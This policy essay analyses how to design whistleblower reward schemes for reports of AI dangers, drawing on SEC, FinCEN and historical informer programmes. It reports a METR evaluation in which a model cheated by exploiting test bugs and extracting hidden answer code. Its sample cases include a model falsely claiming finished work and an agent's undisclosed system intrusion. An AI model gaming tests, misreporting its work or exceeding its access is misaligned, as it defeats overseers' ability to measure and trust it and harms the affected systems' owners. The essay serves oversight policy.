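Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* describes how private informers in England once prosecuted minor offences, often for half the fine. Many took bribes to drop their cases. But when anyone could prosecute, some notorious offenders refused to pay, because another informer might bring the same case the next day.

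The number of people who know about an AI danger should matter in the same way. A developer might be able to buy the silence of one engineer who found a dangerous capability, but buying the silence of a whole testing team would be much harder. The agency can reward more than one person for the same matter, so that an employee who refuses a bribe can still be rewarded if a colleague reported first. It should also watch for bribes that look like ordinary employment terms, such as equity that depends on signing an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused.

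### When there is no penalty

A reward scheme for reports of AI dangers can't cap rewards at the size of the fine when there is no fine, but ignoring the risk of collusion would be a mistake.

Garoupa and Klerman describe a British law of 1744 that offered 10 shillings to anyone who handed a beggar to a magistrate. The beggar paid no fine and usually spent a few days in a house of correction. Many beggars apparently thought a few shillings were worth that punishment, so they agreed to be caught in exchange for a share of the reward. A historian quoted in the article says this was common everywhere.

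The beggars still faced a punishment, but they lost too little from it. As a general rule, the reward should be less than everything the people who would have to stage the offence would lose, including fines, time in prison, missed work and damage to their reputation. Fines are the easiest of these losses to measure.

A large AI developer would lose far more from a suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 than it could gain from a share of a $1 million reward, so it would not risk one even if there were no fine.

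A tiny company has much less to lose. A two-person start-up could skip a required test on a model that nobody uses, and a friend who works there as a contractor could report it and collect the $10,000 that the sample severity scale offers at Level 1. If the only consequence is an order to do the test, the three of them could share the money and try again with another model. Small rewards are therefore easier to abuse than large ones, because a catastrophic danger is much harder to stage. The agency could limit the scheme to developers above a certain size, or pay only once for the same kind of failure at one company.

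Collusion between employees is harder to prevent. Keeping the reward below the fine doesn't deter it, because the employer pays the fine. Suppose an engineer deliberately removes a safeguard and a colleague reports it. The developer pays a $10 million fine and the colleague receives $3 million. If the engineer loses her job and two years' pay, at a cost of $1.1 million, the pair are still $1.9 million ahead. The prospect of criminal charges should discourage most people, but the risk of collusion is still an argument against multimillion-dollar rewards for anything that one employee could bring about alone.

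### How large a reward becomes counterproductive

Even without fraud, a very large reward can make a company worse at handling its own problems. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the reward for external reports at first makes employees more likely to report internally, but past a certain point it makes them less likely to, and eventually the chance falls to zero. The government has to weigh internal reports, which can prevent harm, against external ones, which deter offenders. This is a strong reason to limit rewards in AI, since a developer that learns of a flaw early can fix it before release. But the model can't be used to work out whether the turning point for an engineer on $557,000 a year is $1 million or $20 million.

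Employers may also avoid hiring people who might report them. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer who may turn down a productive worker for this reason. At an AI company, that worker might well be the safety researcher who is best at finding dangers. A legal duty to test AI models would limit this problem, because the developer would have to hire someone to do the tests.

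Rewards that grow with the damage can encourage people to wait before reporting. In *Whistle Blowing*, Depoorter and De Mot (2004) criticize rewards based on the money recovered from fraud for this reason. They think competition between whistleblowers only partly solves the problem, because stigma deters many of them from reporting. A severity scale could have the same effect. Under the sample scale, an employee who knows about a well-guarded but dangerous model could earn $250,000 by reporting it now, or $1 million by waiting until the safeguards fail.

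The calculations suggest raising the Level 3 reward on that scale from $250,000 to $700,000. If the agency rewards 80 percent of accurate reports, the Anthropic engineer needs about $700,000 to cover her expected loss, or about $350,000 if the law would return half of it. A reward of $250,000 is too low in both cases, unless she would accept the remaining loss for reasons of conscience. A reward of $700,000 would cover her loss without any help from the courts, and would reduce the gain from waiting for Level 4 from $750,000 to $300,000. With six Level 3 reports a year, the total cost of rewards in the earlier example would rise from $4.3 million to $7 million.

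The $1 million reward at Level 4 is enough if the agency pays 80 percent of the time. At 50 percent it falls slightly short, so the agency would do better to make payment more reliable before raising the reward.

Level 2 is harder to fix. The employee with Report C would get $50,000, less than a tenth of her expected loss. Paying $700,000 for each of the 12 Level 2 reports in the example would cost $8.4 million a year, mostly for incidents that did limited harm. It would be more sensible to reduce her potential loss by hiding her identity and ensuring she can recover her pay and equity if the company finds out she made the report.

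## Confirm the report and decide when to pay

An employee can count on a $700,000 reward only if someone will confirm that her report is true. In a percentage scheme, the judgment or settlement that produces the money also establishes most of the facts. An agency that doesn't wait for a fine has to establish the facts itself and say in advance how sure it must be before it pays.

A sensible minimum for paying a reward is the ordinary civil standard, that the claim is more likely true than not. Reasonable belief is enough to protect someone from retaliation, but a reward requires more. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, would exclude too many accurate reports. The agency has to establish what the model did, what limit applied and what the developer told other people, but it doesn't have to prove any harm.

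### From a tip to a confirmed finding

Officials should secure the records before the developer learns that anyone has reported it. They would order the developer to preserve the model, the test results, the activity logs and staff messages about them. Asking for every safety test from a three-month period would avoid revealing which one the employee knew about. Speed matters most for Report C, the undisclosed intrusion. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the intrusion in the Medicare case. If a developer took that long but deleted its logs after 30 days, officials would have no logs to inspect.

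Next, officials have to identify the version of the model and the test conditions. A developer could answer Report A by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the version that failed was not the one it released. Officials can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They also need to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and whether its safeguards were on. In Report B, the model might cross the cyber threshold without safeguards but stay well below it with them.

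For Report A, officials can then repeat the test, but an AI model doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose the developer's limit allows the model to falsely claim it finished the work in 1 percent of tasks, and the released model does so in 3 percent. If officials repeat the test with 100 tasks, they have about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one false claim and wrongly clearing the developer. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of wrongly clearing the developer is close to zero.

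Officials may be able to confirm Report B without building another working attack, because the developer's own record can prove the omission. They would need new tests only to decide how dangerous the model is, and so how much to pay. Repeating the event in Report C would mean another intrusion, so officials should instead compare the agent's logs with those of the system it entered. If both contain the same requests at the same times, the developer will find it hard to deny the intrusion.

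Officials must compare the result with the limit that applied on the day of the test or release. They should keep their own dated copies of developers' policies because the policies can change.

Finally, they need a timeline of what the developer knew and whom it told. In Report A, this runs from the failed test to the release and includes the developer's public statements about the model's safety. In Report B, it runs from the test result to the reporting deadline. In Report C, the developer might claim to have told the victim by writing to a general address for tips, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. The rules should therefore say which contact a developer must notify.

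### One model, three measurements

Even a careful test can leave a capability in dispute. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

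But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the testers score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
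|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three treatments are defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so the usual rule makes sense. But if officials are worried about cyberattacks, the theft may be the skill they want to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids this choice, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

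Suppose a law required developers to report any model with a time horizon of more than 24 hours. The developer would cite the estimate of 11.3 hours and say it had nothing to report, and an employee seeking a reward would cite 71 or 270 hours. Statistics wouldn't settle the argument, because even the interval around the lowest estimate extends past 24 hours.

METR still used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. An expert panel could weigh several kinds of evidence in the same way. But OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, and an agency investigating a developer could not rely on that developer's own figures to clear it.

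A legislature could avoid much of this by fixing the scoring rule in advance. Better still, it could require the developer to report the result under each reasonable rule. An employee would then only have to prove that the developer had left out one of those results. The cheating could also help confirm a report like Report A, since an attempt that is useless for measuring a model's skill may be good evidence that the model breaks rules.

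### Who should check, and what they may see

A regulator should lead the investigation because it can order a developer to hand over records, but it may have no staff who understand them. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts or ready access to them. A government AI institute could supply these experts. But if the institute depends on developers for early access to their models, it has a reason not to upset those developers.

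Licensed auditors could help when several reports arrive at once. The agency should choose and pay them, because a developer that pays its own auditor can switch to another. A panel of outside experts would be too slow to secure logs but would suit a dispute like the one over time horizons.

Testing by agreement with the developer isn't enough, because someone checking a whistleblower's report needs a legal right to reach an unwelcome finding and act on it. OpenAI gave METR access to the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR understood this review to be about confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as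 formal oversight.

The testers also used the model through a connection to the developer's systems. This is fine when the developer is cooperating, but in a dispute the developer could connect officials to a different version, so officials would need to inspect the model's files directly.

The regulator could collect the records and make an initial check, the institute or an auditor could make a separate check, and the panel could decide how serious the danger was.

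These people would see trade secrets and perhaps working attack methods. They could do most of the work on the developer's premises, or on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only the results. To grade Report B, the panel needs to know what the attack could break into and how reliably it worked, but it doesn't need the code. The developer could have 10 days to point out trade secrets in a draft finding, but no power to change the conclusion.

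The reporter's identity also needs protection. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) explains that before publishing its orders, the agency removes details that could identify a whistleblower, typically including the case name and the percentage awarded. An AI agency would often have to remove the model's name too.

Employees can also get advice before they report. Ganz and Koch mention Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. If an expert explains that an alarming result is harmless, the agency has one fewer report to check.

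### How many reports would need checking

The SEC's experience suggests that checking reports could take a lot of work. The table extends the 2024 figures with 2025 figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and 2026 figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | People rewarded | Tips for each person rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
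| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | 531 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | 563 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | 400 |

These ratios exaggerate how hard it is to earn a reward. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of those in 2025. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 230 tips for each person it rewarded in 2024 and about 310 in 2025. Most of the rewards were also for tips from earlier years, so nobody can use the table to work out what share of tips succeed.

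The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five people in 2025. But this rule covers reward claims, not tips, and it evidently hasn't stopped two people from sending thousands of tips a year. An AI agency would need a way to set aside repeated reports from the same person without ignoring a new one that might be true.

Schneier and Sanders (2024) warned in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* that AI could increase the number of tips exponentially, even while helping staff to process them. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now causing a surge, although they think some of the tips may eventually produce "compelling" cases. The lawyers may be right about the surge. Although the SEC's totals have barely changed since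 2024, tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose by more than a third between 2024 and 2025.

Suppose an AI agency receives 1,000 reports and 5 percent of them are true. Its check catches 90 percent of the true reports and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones, which include honest mistakes. A second, independent team then checks every report that passed, with the same accuracy.

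| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 950 | 5 percent |
| After one check | 45 | 47.5 | 49 percent |
| After two checks | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94 percent |

About half of the reports that pass a check that is right at least 90 percent of the time are false, because false reports outnumber true ones by so much that even a small error rate lets many through. One check would therefore not meet even the "more likely than not" standard. Two checks meet it easily, and still would if AI-written tips doubled the number of reports to 2,000 without adding any true ones. About 89 percent of the reports that passed would then be true.

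The second check helps this much only if the two teams make different mistakes. If the second team also accepts half of the false reports that the first team accepted, only 63 percent of the reports that pass both checks are true. This could easily happen if both teams used the same test software or relied on the same explanation from the developer. The second team should work from the original records and shouldn't see the first team's conclusion until it has reached its own.

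Two checks also reject about 10 of the 50 true reports. A true report would have an 81 percent chance of confirmation, compared with 90 percent after one check. For the Anthropic engineer in the earlier calculation, this raises the necessary reward from $619,000 to $688,000, just within the proposed $700,000. A third check would raise it to $764,000 and remove only about two more false reports, so it is probably not worth adding.

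If the first check costs $5,000 per report and the second costs $50,000, the total is about $9.6 million, more than the $7 million in rewards in the earlier example. If officials started with a quick reading that cost $500 per report and correctly rejected 700 reports as hopeless, the cost of the first stage would fall from $5 million to $2 million.

### When to pay

The agency could pay at any of four points.

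| Time of payment | What the employee waits for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | An official records the report | Most of the money goes to people whose reports are false |
| Confirmation | The report passes both checks | Some true reports fail |
| Corrective action | Someone removes the danger | The employee can't make anyone act |
| Final penalty | The developer pays a fine | There may never be a fine |

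If the agency paid $10,000 on receipt for each of the 1,000 reports, it would spend $10 million, $9.5 million of it on false reports. Paying on receipt would also attract many more false reports.

Waiting for a penalty protects public money, but it can leave a useful whistleblower with nothing. In 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time. It paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money from the offender.

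Penalties also depend on who runs the agency. The SEC's enforcement actions fell from 456 in 2025 to 348 in 2026, as its new leadership pursued what it calls "quality over quantity", according to Legal 500. Rewards rose from $60 million to more than $158 million that year, presumably because many came from older cases. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still sees signs that the agency has become stingier. An employee who reports now can't know what the agency's priorities will be when her case ends.

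Corrective action is closer to the goal of a safety scheme. But a regulator might confirm a danger and then do nothing, out of caution or political pressure, and the employee would lose a reward that depended on correction. In Report C, the intrusion is already over, so the parties could argue about what counts as a correction.

Confirmation is the best time for the main payment, because by then the employee has supplied what the agency wanted. Other payments could come before and after it:

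- When a report passes the first check, the agency refunds up to $10,000 of the employee's legal and other costs, on production of receipts.
- When it passes the second, the agency pays the full reward for the lowest level of danger that the evidence supports.
- If the expert panel later decides that the danger was more serious, the agency pays the difference.
- If a fine follows, the employee receives a percentage of it, minus any reward the agency has already paid.

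In the example, refunds would cost at most $925,000, about half of it for reports that turn out to be false. Refunds are a fairly cheap way to help people who can't afford a lawyer. Nobody would profit, because the refunds cover only money people have already spent.

For Report B, the employee would receive $700,000 once the report was confirmed if the safeguards seemed strong, and another $300,000 if the panel found that outsiders could easily steal the model. If the regulator then collected a $10 million fine and set her share at 15 percent, her total reward would be $1.5 million. She would already have been paid $1 million, so she would be due another $500,000.

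Paying in stages is especially useful for Report A, because the employee may not know how dangerous the released model is. The agency could pay $50,000 as soon as it confirmed the failed test and the release, and a further $650,000 if later cyber tests showed that the model could do serious damage. The employee who filed Report C would probably receive a single payment of $50,000, since the agency could use the logs to answer most of its questions at once.

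The agency should also set itself deadlines. Ganz and Koch point to the European Union's whistleblower directive, which requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Three months should usually be enough for the first check. Testing a powerful model may take longer, but the employee would at least know whether the agency was taking her report seriously.

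### If the agency refuses

SEC staff send the claimant a preliminary decision, and she can ask them to reconsider it. In 2024 the SEC received 396 applications for rewards and 49 requests for reconsideration. The staff then send a proposed final decision to the commissioners, any of whom can ask for a further review within 30 days. If the final answer is still no, the claimant has 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court.

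Critics doubt that the agency always follows its own rules. GIR (2026), a legal news service, found that the SEC had refused more than 85 percent of claims in a year, and former agency lawyers said that many recent refusals by the SEC and the CFTC had departed from established processes. The refusal rate alone is weak evidence, because anyone can apply after a successful case, including people who contributed nothing. At least one of the critics now works for a law firm that could benefit from more generous rewards. But the complaint about process is more serious, because a right of appeal is much less useful if officials don't explain their decisions properly.

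The SEC's process also wouldn't cover the most likely dispute in an AI scheme, which is over whether a report was confirmed. If the SEC reads a whistleblower's tip and never brings a case, she gets no decision that she can appeal. An AI agency that pays once it confirms a report would have to let people challenge a finding that their report was unconfirmed.

An unlimited right to another check, however, would undo much of the first check's screening. If everyone refused in the example had one more check of the same accuracy, about nine more true reports would pass, but so would 47 more false ones. Only half of all successful reports would then be true.

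A better rule would give a new check only to people who had passed the first check and failed the second. This would confirm about four more true reports and about two more false ones, so around 91 percent of confirmed reports would still be true. A true report's chance of being confirmed would rise from 81 to 89 percent, so the reward that the Anthropic engineer needs would fall to about $625,000. People who failed the first check could submit new evidence or ask a different official to look for a clear mistake, such as a test on the wrong version of the model.

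Officials who refused a report should not decide the appeal, and a court should be able to correct legal errors. The employee also needs to know why officials refused her report, although the reasons may be in logs she has no right to see. The agency could give her a summary without the secret details and let an independent expert with security clearance examine the full file on her behalf. If officials had tested the wrong version, for example, the expert could tell the appeal panel without revealing to the employee how the attack worked.

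## Decide who may claim, and whom they must tell first

Most schemes deny rewards to some people because of their jobs, or because they took part in the offence, even when their reports are confirmed. These exclusions could do a lot of damage in AI, where only a handful of people may see the evidence. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026) sets out the Treasury's proposed scheme for money laundering and sanctions offences. The scheme deals with most kinds of claimant, so it is a useful model to test.

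### Current and former employees

Under FinCEN's proposal, an ordinary employee can claim a reward even if she heard about the offence from someone else, as long as her knowledge doesn't come only from public sources. An AI scheme should keep this rule. In Report A, the failed evaluation, an engineer might read the test result in a message and learn from a colleague that managers released the model anyway. Second-hand evidence is more likely to be wrong, but the agency's two checks should catch most mistakes.

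The whistleblower must also come forward before officials ask about the matter. The SEC counts requests made to her or her representative, such as a lawyer. FinCEN would, in some circumstances, also count a request to her employer. That would be a mistake in AI, because if one employee's report led officials to ask a developer for three months of safety tests, the request could disqualify all her colleagues.

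Former employees can claim on the same terms. They no longer have a job to lose, but their evidence gets older and they may have waited too long. Constantine Cannon's *Stream of SEC Whistleblower Awards Continues with Five New Awards* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the SEC paid $180,000 to one person and $130,000 to another who had contributed equally to the same case. The second received 28 percent less because they had delayed for about 15 months.

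A new model may replace a dangerous one in less time than that, so an AI agency could reasonably deduct more for a long delay. It should be strict with someone who waited for the next chance to sell her shares, and lenient with someone who kept quiet because of a threatening agreement.

### Foreign nationals and officials

FinCEN would accept claims from people of any nationality, and an AI scheme should too, since many AI employees in the United States are foreigners. But FinCEN would exclude foreign officials who learn about an offence in the normal course of their work, because paying them could look like interference in another country's affairs. It would also exclude American regulators, police and congressional staff on similar terms, to stop them using privileged access for personal gain.

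In Report C, the undisclosed intrusion, this rule would exclude an Australian official who found the break-in by reading the agency's logs. That seems right, because her government already has the information and can act on it.

The rule would also exclude an evaluator at a foreign government's AI institute, who might see a failed test as early as the developer's own staff. Developers might stop giving such institutes early access if evaluators could earn a personal reward for reporting what they found. The evaluator should still have legal protection if her institute ignores the result and she tells another authority.

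### People who took part

FinCEN's proposed rule would exclude a participant in the wrongdoing only if a court convicts her of a related crime. Reporting would not give her immunity, as the law firm Akin explains in *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, lists her culpability among the factors that would affect the size of her award.

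This is better for AI than the Justice Department's ban on anyone who meaningfully participated. In Report B, about the undisclosed capability, the best witness might be the researcher who left the result out of a summary because her manager told her to. If the scheme excludes her, the agency may never learn that the omission was deliberate.

However, a test based on convictions doesn't work when concealing a danger isn't a crime. No court could convict the manager who ordered the concealment, so he could claim a reward for reporting it. An AI scheme should exclude people who decided to hide a danger, and pay a reduced reward to those who followed their instructions.

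### People whose job is to find the problem

Schemes often restrict claims by compliance staff and auditors because their employer already pays them to find problems. If they could also earn a reward, they might save their findings for the government instead of getting the company to fix the problems. Managers might then stop sharing information with them.

FinCEN would let these people claim, but only after a wait of 120 days. The wait would apply to:

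- officers, directors, trustees and partners who learn of an offence through their position;
- employees whose main duties involve audit or compliance;
- staff of outside firms that a company hires for audit or compliance work;
- anyone who learns of an offence through the company's internal process for finding and dealing with violations.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow a published safety framework, so a safety researcher's evaluations could count as part of the company's process for finding violations, even though she isn't obviously a compliance officer. An AI reward scheme that excluded everyone in these categories would exclude most of the people who see a failed evaluation.

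Suppose 12 people know about a harm: eight evaluators, two compliance officers, a lawyer and a product engineer. If the rules exclude the evaluators and compliance officers, only the engineer could claim a reward, because the lawyer usually couldn't claim for privileged information. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 would protect the evaluators but probably not the engineer.

The scheme should reward evaluators for reporting what the company did with a finding, not for making the finding. An evaluator's salary pays her to discover that a model fails a test, but not to risk her career by revealing that managers released it anyway. The list of findings proposed earlier already requires more than a failed test. The scheme could also require that evaluators, auditors and compliance staff first record the problem in the usual way. Someone who hid a bad result until after the release,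 so that she could report the release, would then get nothing.

FinCEN would refuse rewards for most legally privileged information, because companies might otherwise stop asking for legal advice. An AI scheme should keep this exclusion but state that a developer can't make a test result privileged simply by copying a lawyer into an email.

#### Outside evaluation firms

Only individuals can be whistleblowers under FinCEN's proposal, so an outside firm couldn't claim a reward, but its employees could. This rule makes sense for AI too. A developer would be reluctant to hire an evaluation firm that could earn $700,000 by reporting its client, and the firm would have a reason to exaggerate. An individual evaluator might still need a reward if the developer misreported her results and her own firm kept quiet to avoid losing the contract.

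If the regulator hired the firm, its staff would already be working for the government and should have no claim. Testers who find flaws for a bounty can keep the bounty, but would need evidence of concealment to claim a whistleblower reward.

### A 120-day wait when release is two weeks away

FinCEN says the wait would let companies benefit from investing in compliance by giving them time to assess the information, fix the problem and perhaps report it themselves. According to Mondaq, the rule also requires an internal report first, but FinCEN mentions no such requirement in its explanation. It counts the 120 days from when the person obtained the information, so a compliance officer could apparently tell no one for four months and then claim.

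Suppose an evaluator learns today that a model has failed a serious safety test, and the developer plans to release the model in 14 days. The table shows when she could tell the agency and still qualify for a reward.

| Required wait | Earliest eligible report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | Day 120 | 106 days after release |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 16 days after release |
| 5 days | Day 5 | 9 days before release |
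| None | Today | 14 days before release |

Under FinCEN's rule, she could report today, but she would lose the reward if she did. She would earn it only by reporting more than three months too late to stop the release.

The wait would also fail in a case like Report C, because there would be nothing left to reveal by the time it ended. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. A member of that team who learned of it that day couldn't have made an eligible report until 10 December, three months after OpenAI told the Australian agency.

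The evaluator who waits also risks a colleague in another job reporting the same facts on the first day, in which case her information would no longer be new. FinCEN's proposal partly solves this by treating information as submitted on the day the whistleblower told her employer, if she later tells FinCEN within a reasonable time. But officials could reduce her reward if they thought she had delayed unreasonably, and FinCEN has left later guidance to define a reasonable time for people who have to wait.

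The chips bill makes exceptions to its exclusion of compliance staff, and an AI scheme could likewise let employees skip the wait when a danger is urgent. The exception should depend on what the employee reasonably believed, because a developer can bring a release forward. It should also cover use inside the company, because a model like the one in Report B could be stolen or act without permission before release.

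A simpler rule would let a whistleblower tell the company and the agency on the same day. The company could still fix the problem or postpone the release, and would lose only the chance to do so without the government knowing. If the failure is in the past and poses no continuing danger, such as a missing record for a withdrawn model, waiting 30 days to tell the agency would do little harm.

### Whether to tell the company first

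Companies have a good argument for hearing about a problem first. They can usually fix it faster than an agency can investigate it, and a manager may know that an alarming result has a harmless explanation. But the terms of a reward can encourage employees to go to an agency first.

The Justice Department's pilot program, for example, rewards only information that the department doesn't already have. If an employee tells her company and it reports itself before she does, she may no longer qualify for a reward. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns that employees are therefore more likely to go to the department without telling their companies. If an employee who complained internally reports to the department first, her company can still qualify for lenient treatment by reporting itself within 120 days of her internal complaint.

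A reward set as a percentage of the money collected can have the same effect. On 30 September 2025 the SEC awarded $3.36 million to someone who had first complained internally. The company had responded by repaying the people it had harmed, as Radical Compliance's *An Intriguing Whistleblower Award Case* reports. The whistleblower then went to the SEC and argued that the repayments should count towards the reward, since the internal complaint had caused them. The SEC refused because it hadn't ordered or collected that money.

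Suppose a company owes its customers $40 million and also faces a $10 million penalty. If an employee goes straight to the SEC and it collects both sums, her reward is between $5 million and $15 million. If she tells the company first and it repays the customers voluntarily, her reward is between $1 million and $3 million. The SEC can raise her percentage for using the internal system, but even the $3 million maximum is less than the $5 million minimum for going straight to the SEC.

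This may not change many decisions. A whistleblower lawyer told Radical Compliance that most people who complain internally don't yet see themselves as whistleblowers, and that they go outside the company later, when it does nothing or punishes them. But an employee who has taken legal advice will know whether reporting internally or externally first pays more.

A scheme that pays fixed sums could create the same problem in another form. Under the sample severity scale, reporting a model with weak safeguards is a Level 4 case and earns $1 million. If an employee tells the developer first, and it strengthens the safeguards before she reports to the agency, the danger falls to Level 3 and she loses $300,000, even though her warning made the model safer.

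FinCEN's rule on dates suggests a remedy for a whistleblower who tells her company first. The agency could grade the danger as it was when she told the company, provided she then told the agency within, say, 30 days. FinCEN would also give her credit if the company passed on her information itself, so she would not need to race the company to the agency. If the company fixed the fault before release and had hidden nothing, there would be no listed finding and no public reward, although the company could choose to pay her.

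Nobody should have to tell the company first. FinCEN would not require it either, according to McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). An internal report can reveal who is complaining and give managers time to delete logs. Many employees are already wary. Mondaq cites figures from Ethico, which studies company hotlines, showing that 68 percent of callers gave their names in 2025, down from 73 percent the year before. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, has asked for a way to talk quietly to regulators while keeping a job.

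### Several people with the same evidence

The SEC can reward several people for one case and pay them different amounts. Wilmoth's *SEC Whistleblowers Receive $18 Million After Tips Lead to Return of Funds* describes a case in which three people who had reported separately shared $18 million. The first person's information was the main reason for opening the investigation. People can also claim jointly. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026) records that its staff recommended one percentage for a single claimant and considered joint claimants separately.

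Splitting a large penalty may still leave everyone with enough, but splitting a fixed reward may not. If five evaluators shared $700,000, each would get $140,000, about a quarter of the Anthropic engineer's expected loss of $557,000. Paying each of them the full $700,000 would cost $3.5 million and encourage people to bring in friends who had nothing to add.

The agency could instead pay the first reporter in full and set aside up to the same amount for others who supply new evidence. A group that reported together could share both sums, so five evaluators would get $280,000 each. That is only half of the engineer's expected loss, but a developer would find it harder to punish five people than one. If acting together reduced each person's chance of losing two years' pay from 50 to 20 percent, her expected loss would fall to about $223,000, which an 80 percent chance of receiving $280,000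 would just cover.

This could double the cost of a Level 3 matter to $1.4 million. In return, the agency would get witnesses who could confirm each other's accounts.

### Agreements that sign away the reward

Someone who qualifies under all these rules may already have given up her reward in a contract. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with its staff. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represented OpenAI whistleblowers, says the complaint made four main allegations:

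- clauses against criticising the company had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained the unlawful terms;
- staff had to waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The last allegation matters most here. An employer can buy silence much more cheaply with a waiver than with a bribe, because an employee may sign the waiver years before she learns of any danger.

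OpenAI had already changed some of its terms by then. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how, in May 2024, the news site Vox exposed the exit agreements that had put Kokotajlo's equity at risk. People who signed could not mention that the agreements existed. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the equity provisions, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

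The company promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from the ban unless it was mutual. Under its policy on raising concerns, which it put on its website in October 2024, staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI found no public record of whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

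These were real improvements, but they depended on press attention and the company's goodwill. Other developers may not follow. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's safety index scored five of eight companies zero on this subject because they hadn't publicly said that their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements allow staff to report safety concerns.

Existing law wouldn't protect a new reward for reporting AI harms. SEC Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC, and Debevoise reports that the SEC has become less active in enforcing it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop employers from using contracts to remove the rights it creates, but those rights don't include a reward.

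A reward scheme needs its own rule that cancels any agreement to waive a reward, hand it to the employer or seek permission before reporting. The rule should cover contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees, and it should apply to agreements they have already signed. Developers should have to tell everyone affected in writing, because a former employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may still obey it.

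The law should also penalize developers for using such a clause. Otherwise, a developer loses nothing by leaving it in and hoping that people believe it. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. A penalty of $10,000 per agreement would cost a developer with 500 of them $5 million.

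## How cash changes reporting, and the safeguards

Protecting an employee's right to a reward is worthwhile only if rewards bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have made. There is fairly good evidence that they do for fraud, but very little about safety.

### Who exposes fraud when there is a reward

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how American corporate frauds came to light. In sectors where employees could claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 38 percent of the frauds, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the sectors differ in other ways. For example, a hospital billing clerk may find fraud easier to spot than a software engineer does.

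Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined lawsuits under the same Act and found that stronger financial incentives were associated with more lawsuits and a larger share that settled. This suggests that the extra cases weren't mostly worthless.

*A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) describes a study by Leder-Luis of fraud against Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. He took four large cases that whistleblowers had started and compared spending on the kinds of care involved with spending on similar care that no whistleblower had challenged. He estimated that the cases deterred more than $18 billion of spending in their first five years, an average of 6.7 times the value of the settlements. That is far more than the roughly $108.5 million of public money spent on all such lawsuits in 2018, though four big successes can't show what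 a typical case achieves.

Rewards also seem to pay for themselves at the SEC. Nyreröd and Spagnolo roughly estimate that the average tip to the SEC brings in $60,498 in sanctions and costs $2,263 to process. Even if the SEC would have collected 90 percent of that money anyway, the remaining $6,050 would more than cover the cost. Nyreröd and Spagnolo favour rewards, and some of their other evidence is praise from the agencies that run the schemes, which they admit is not independent.

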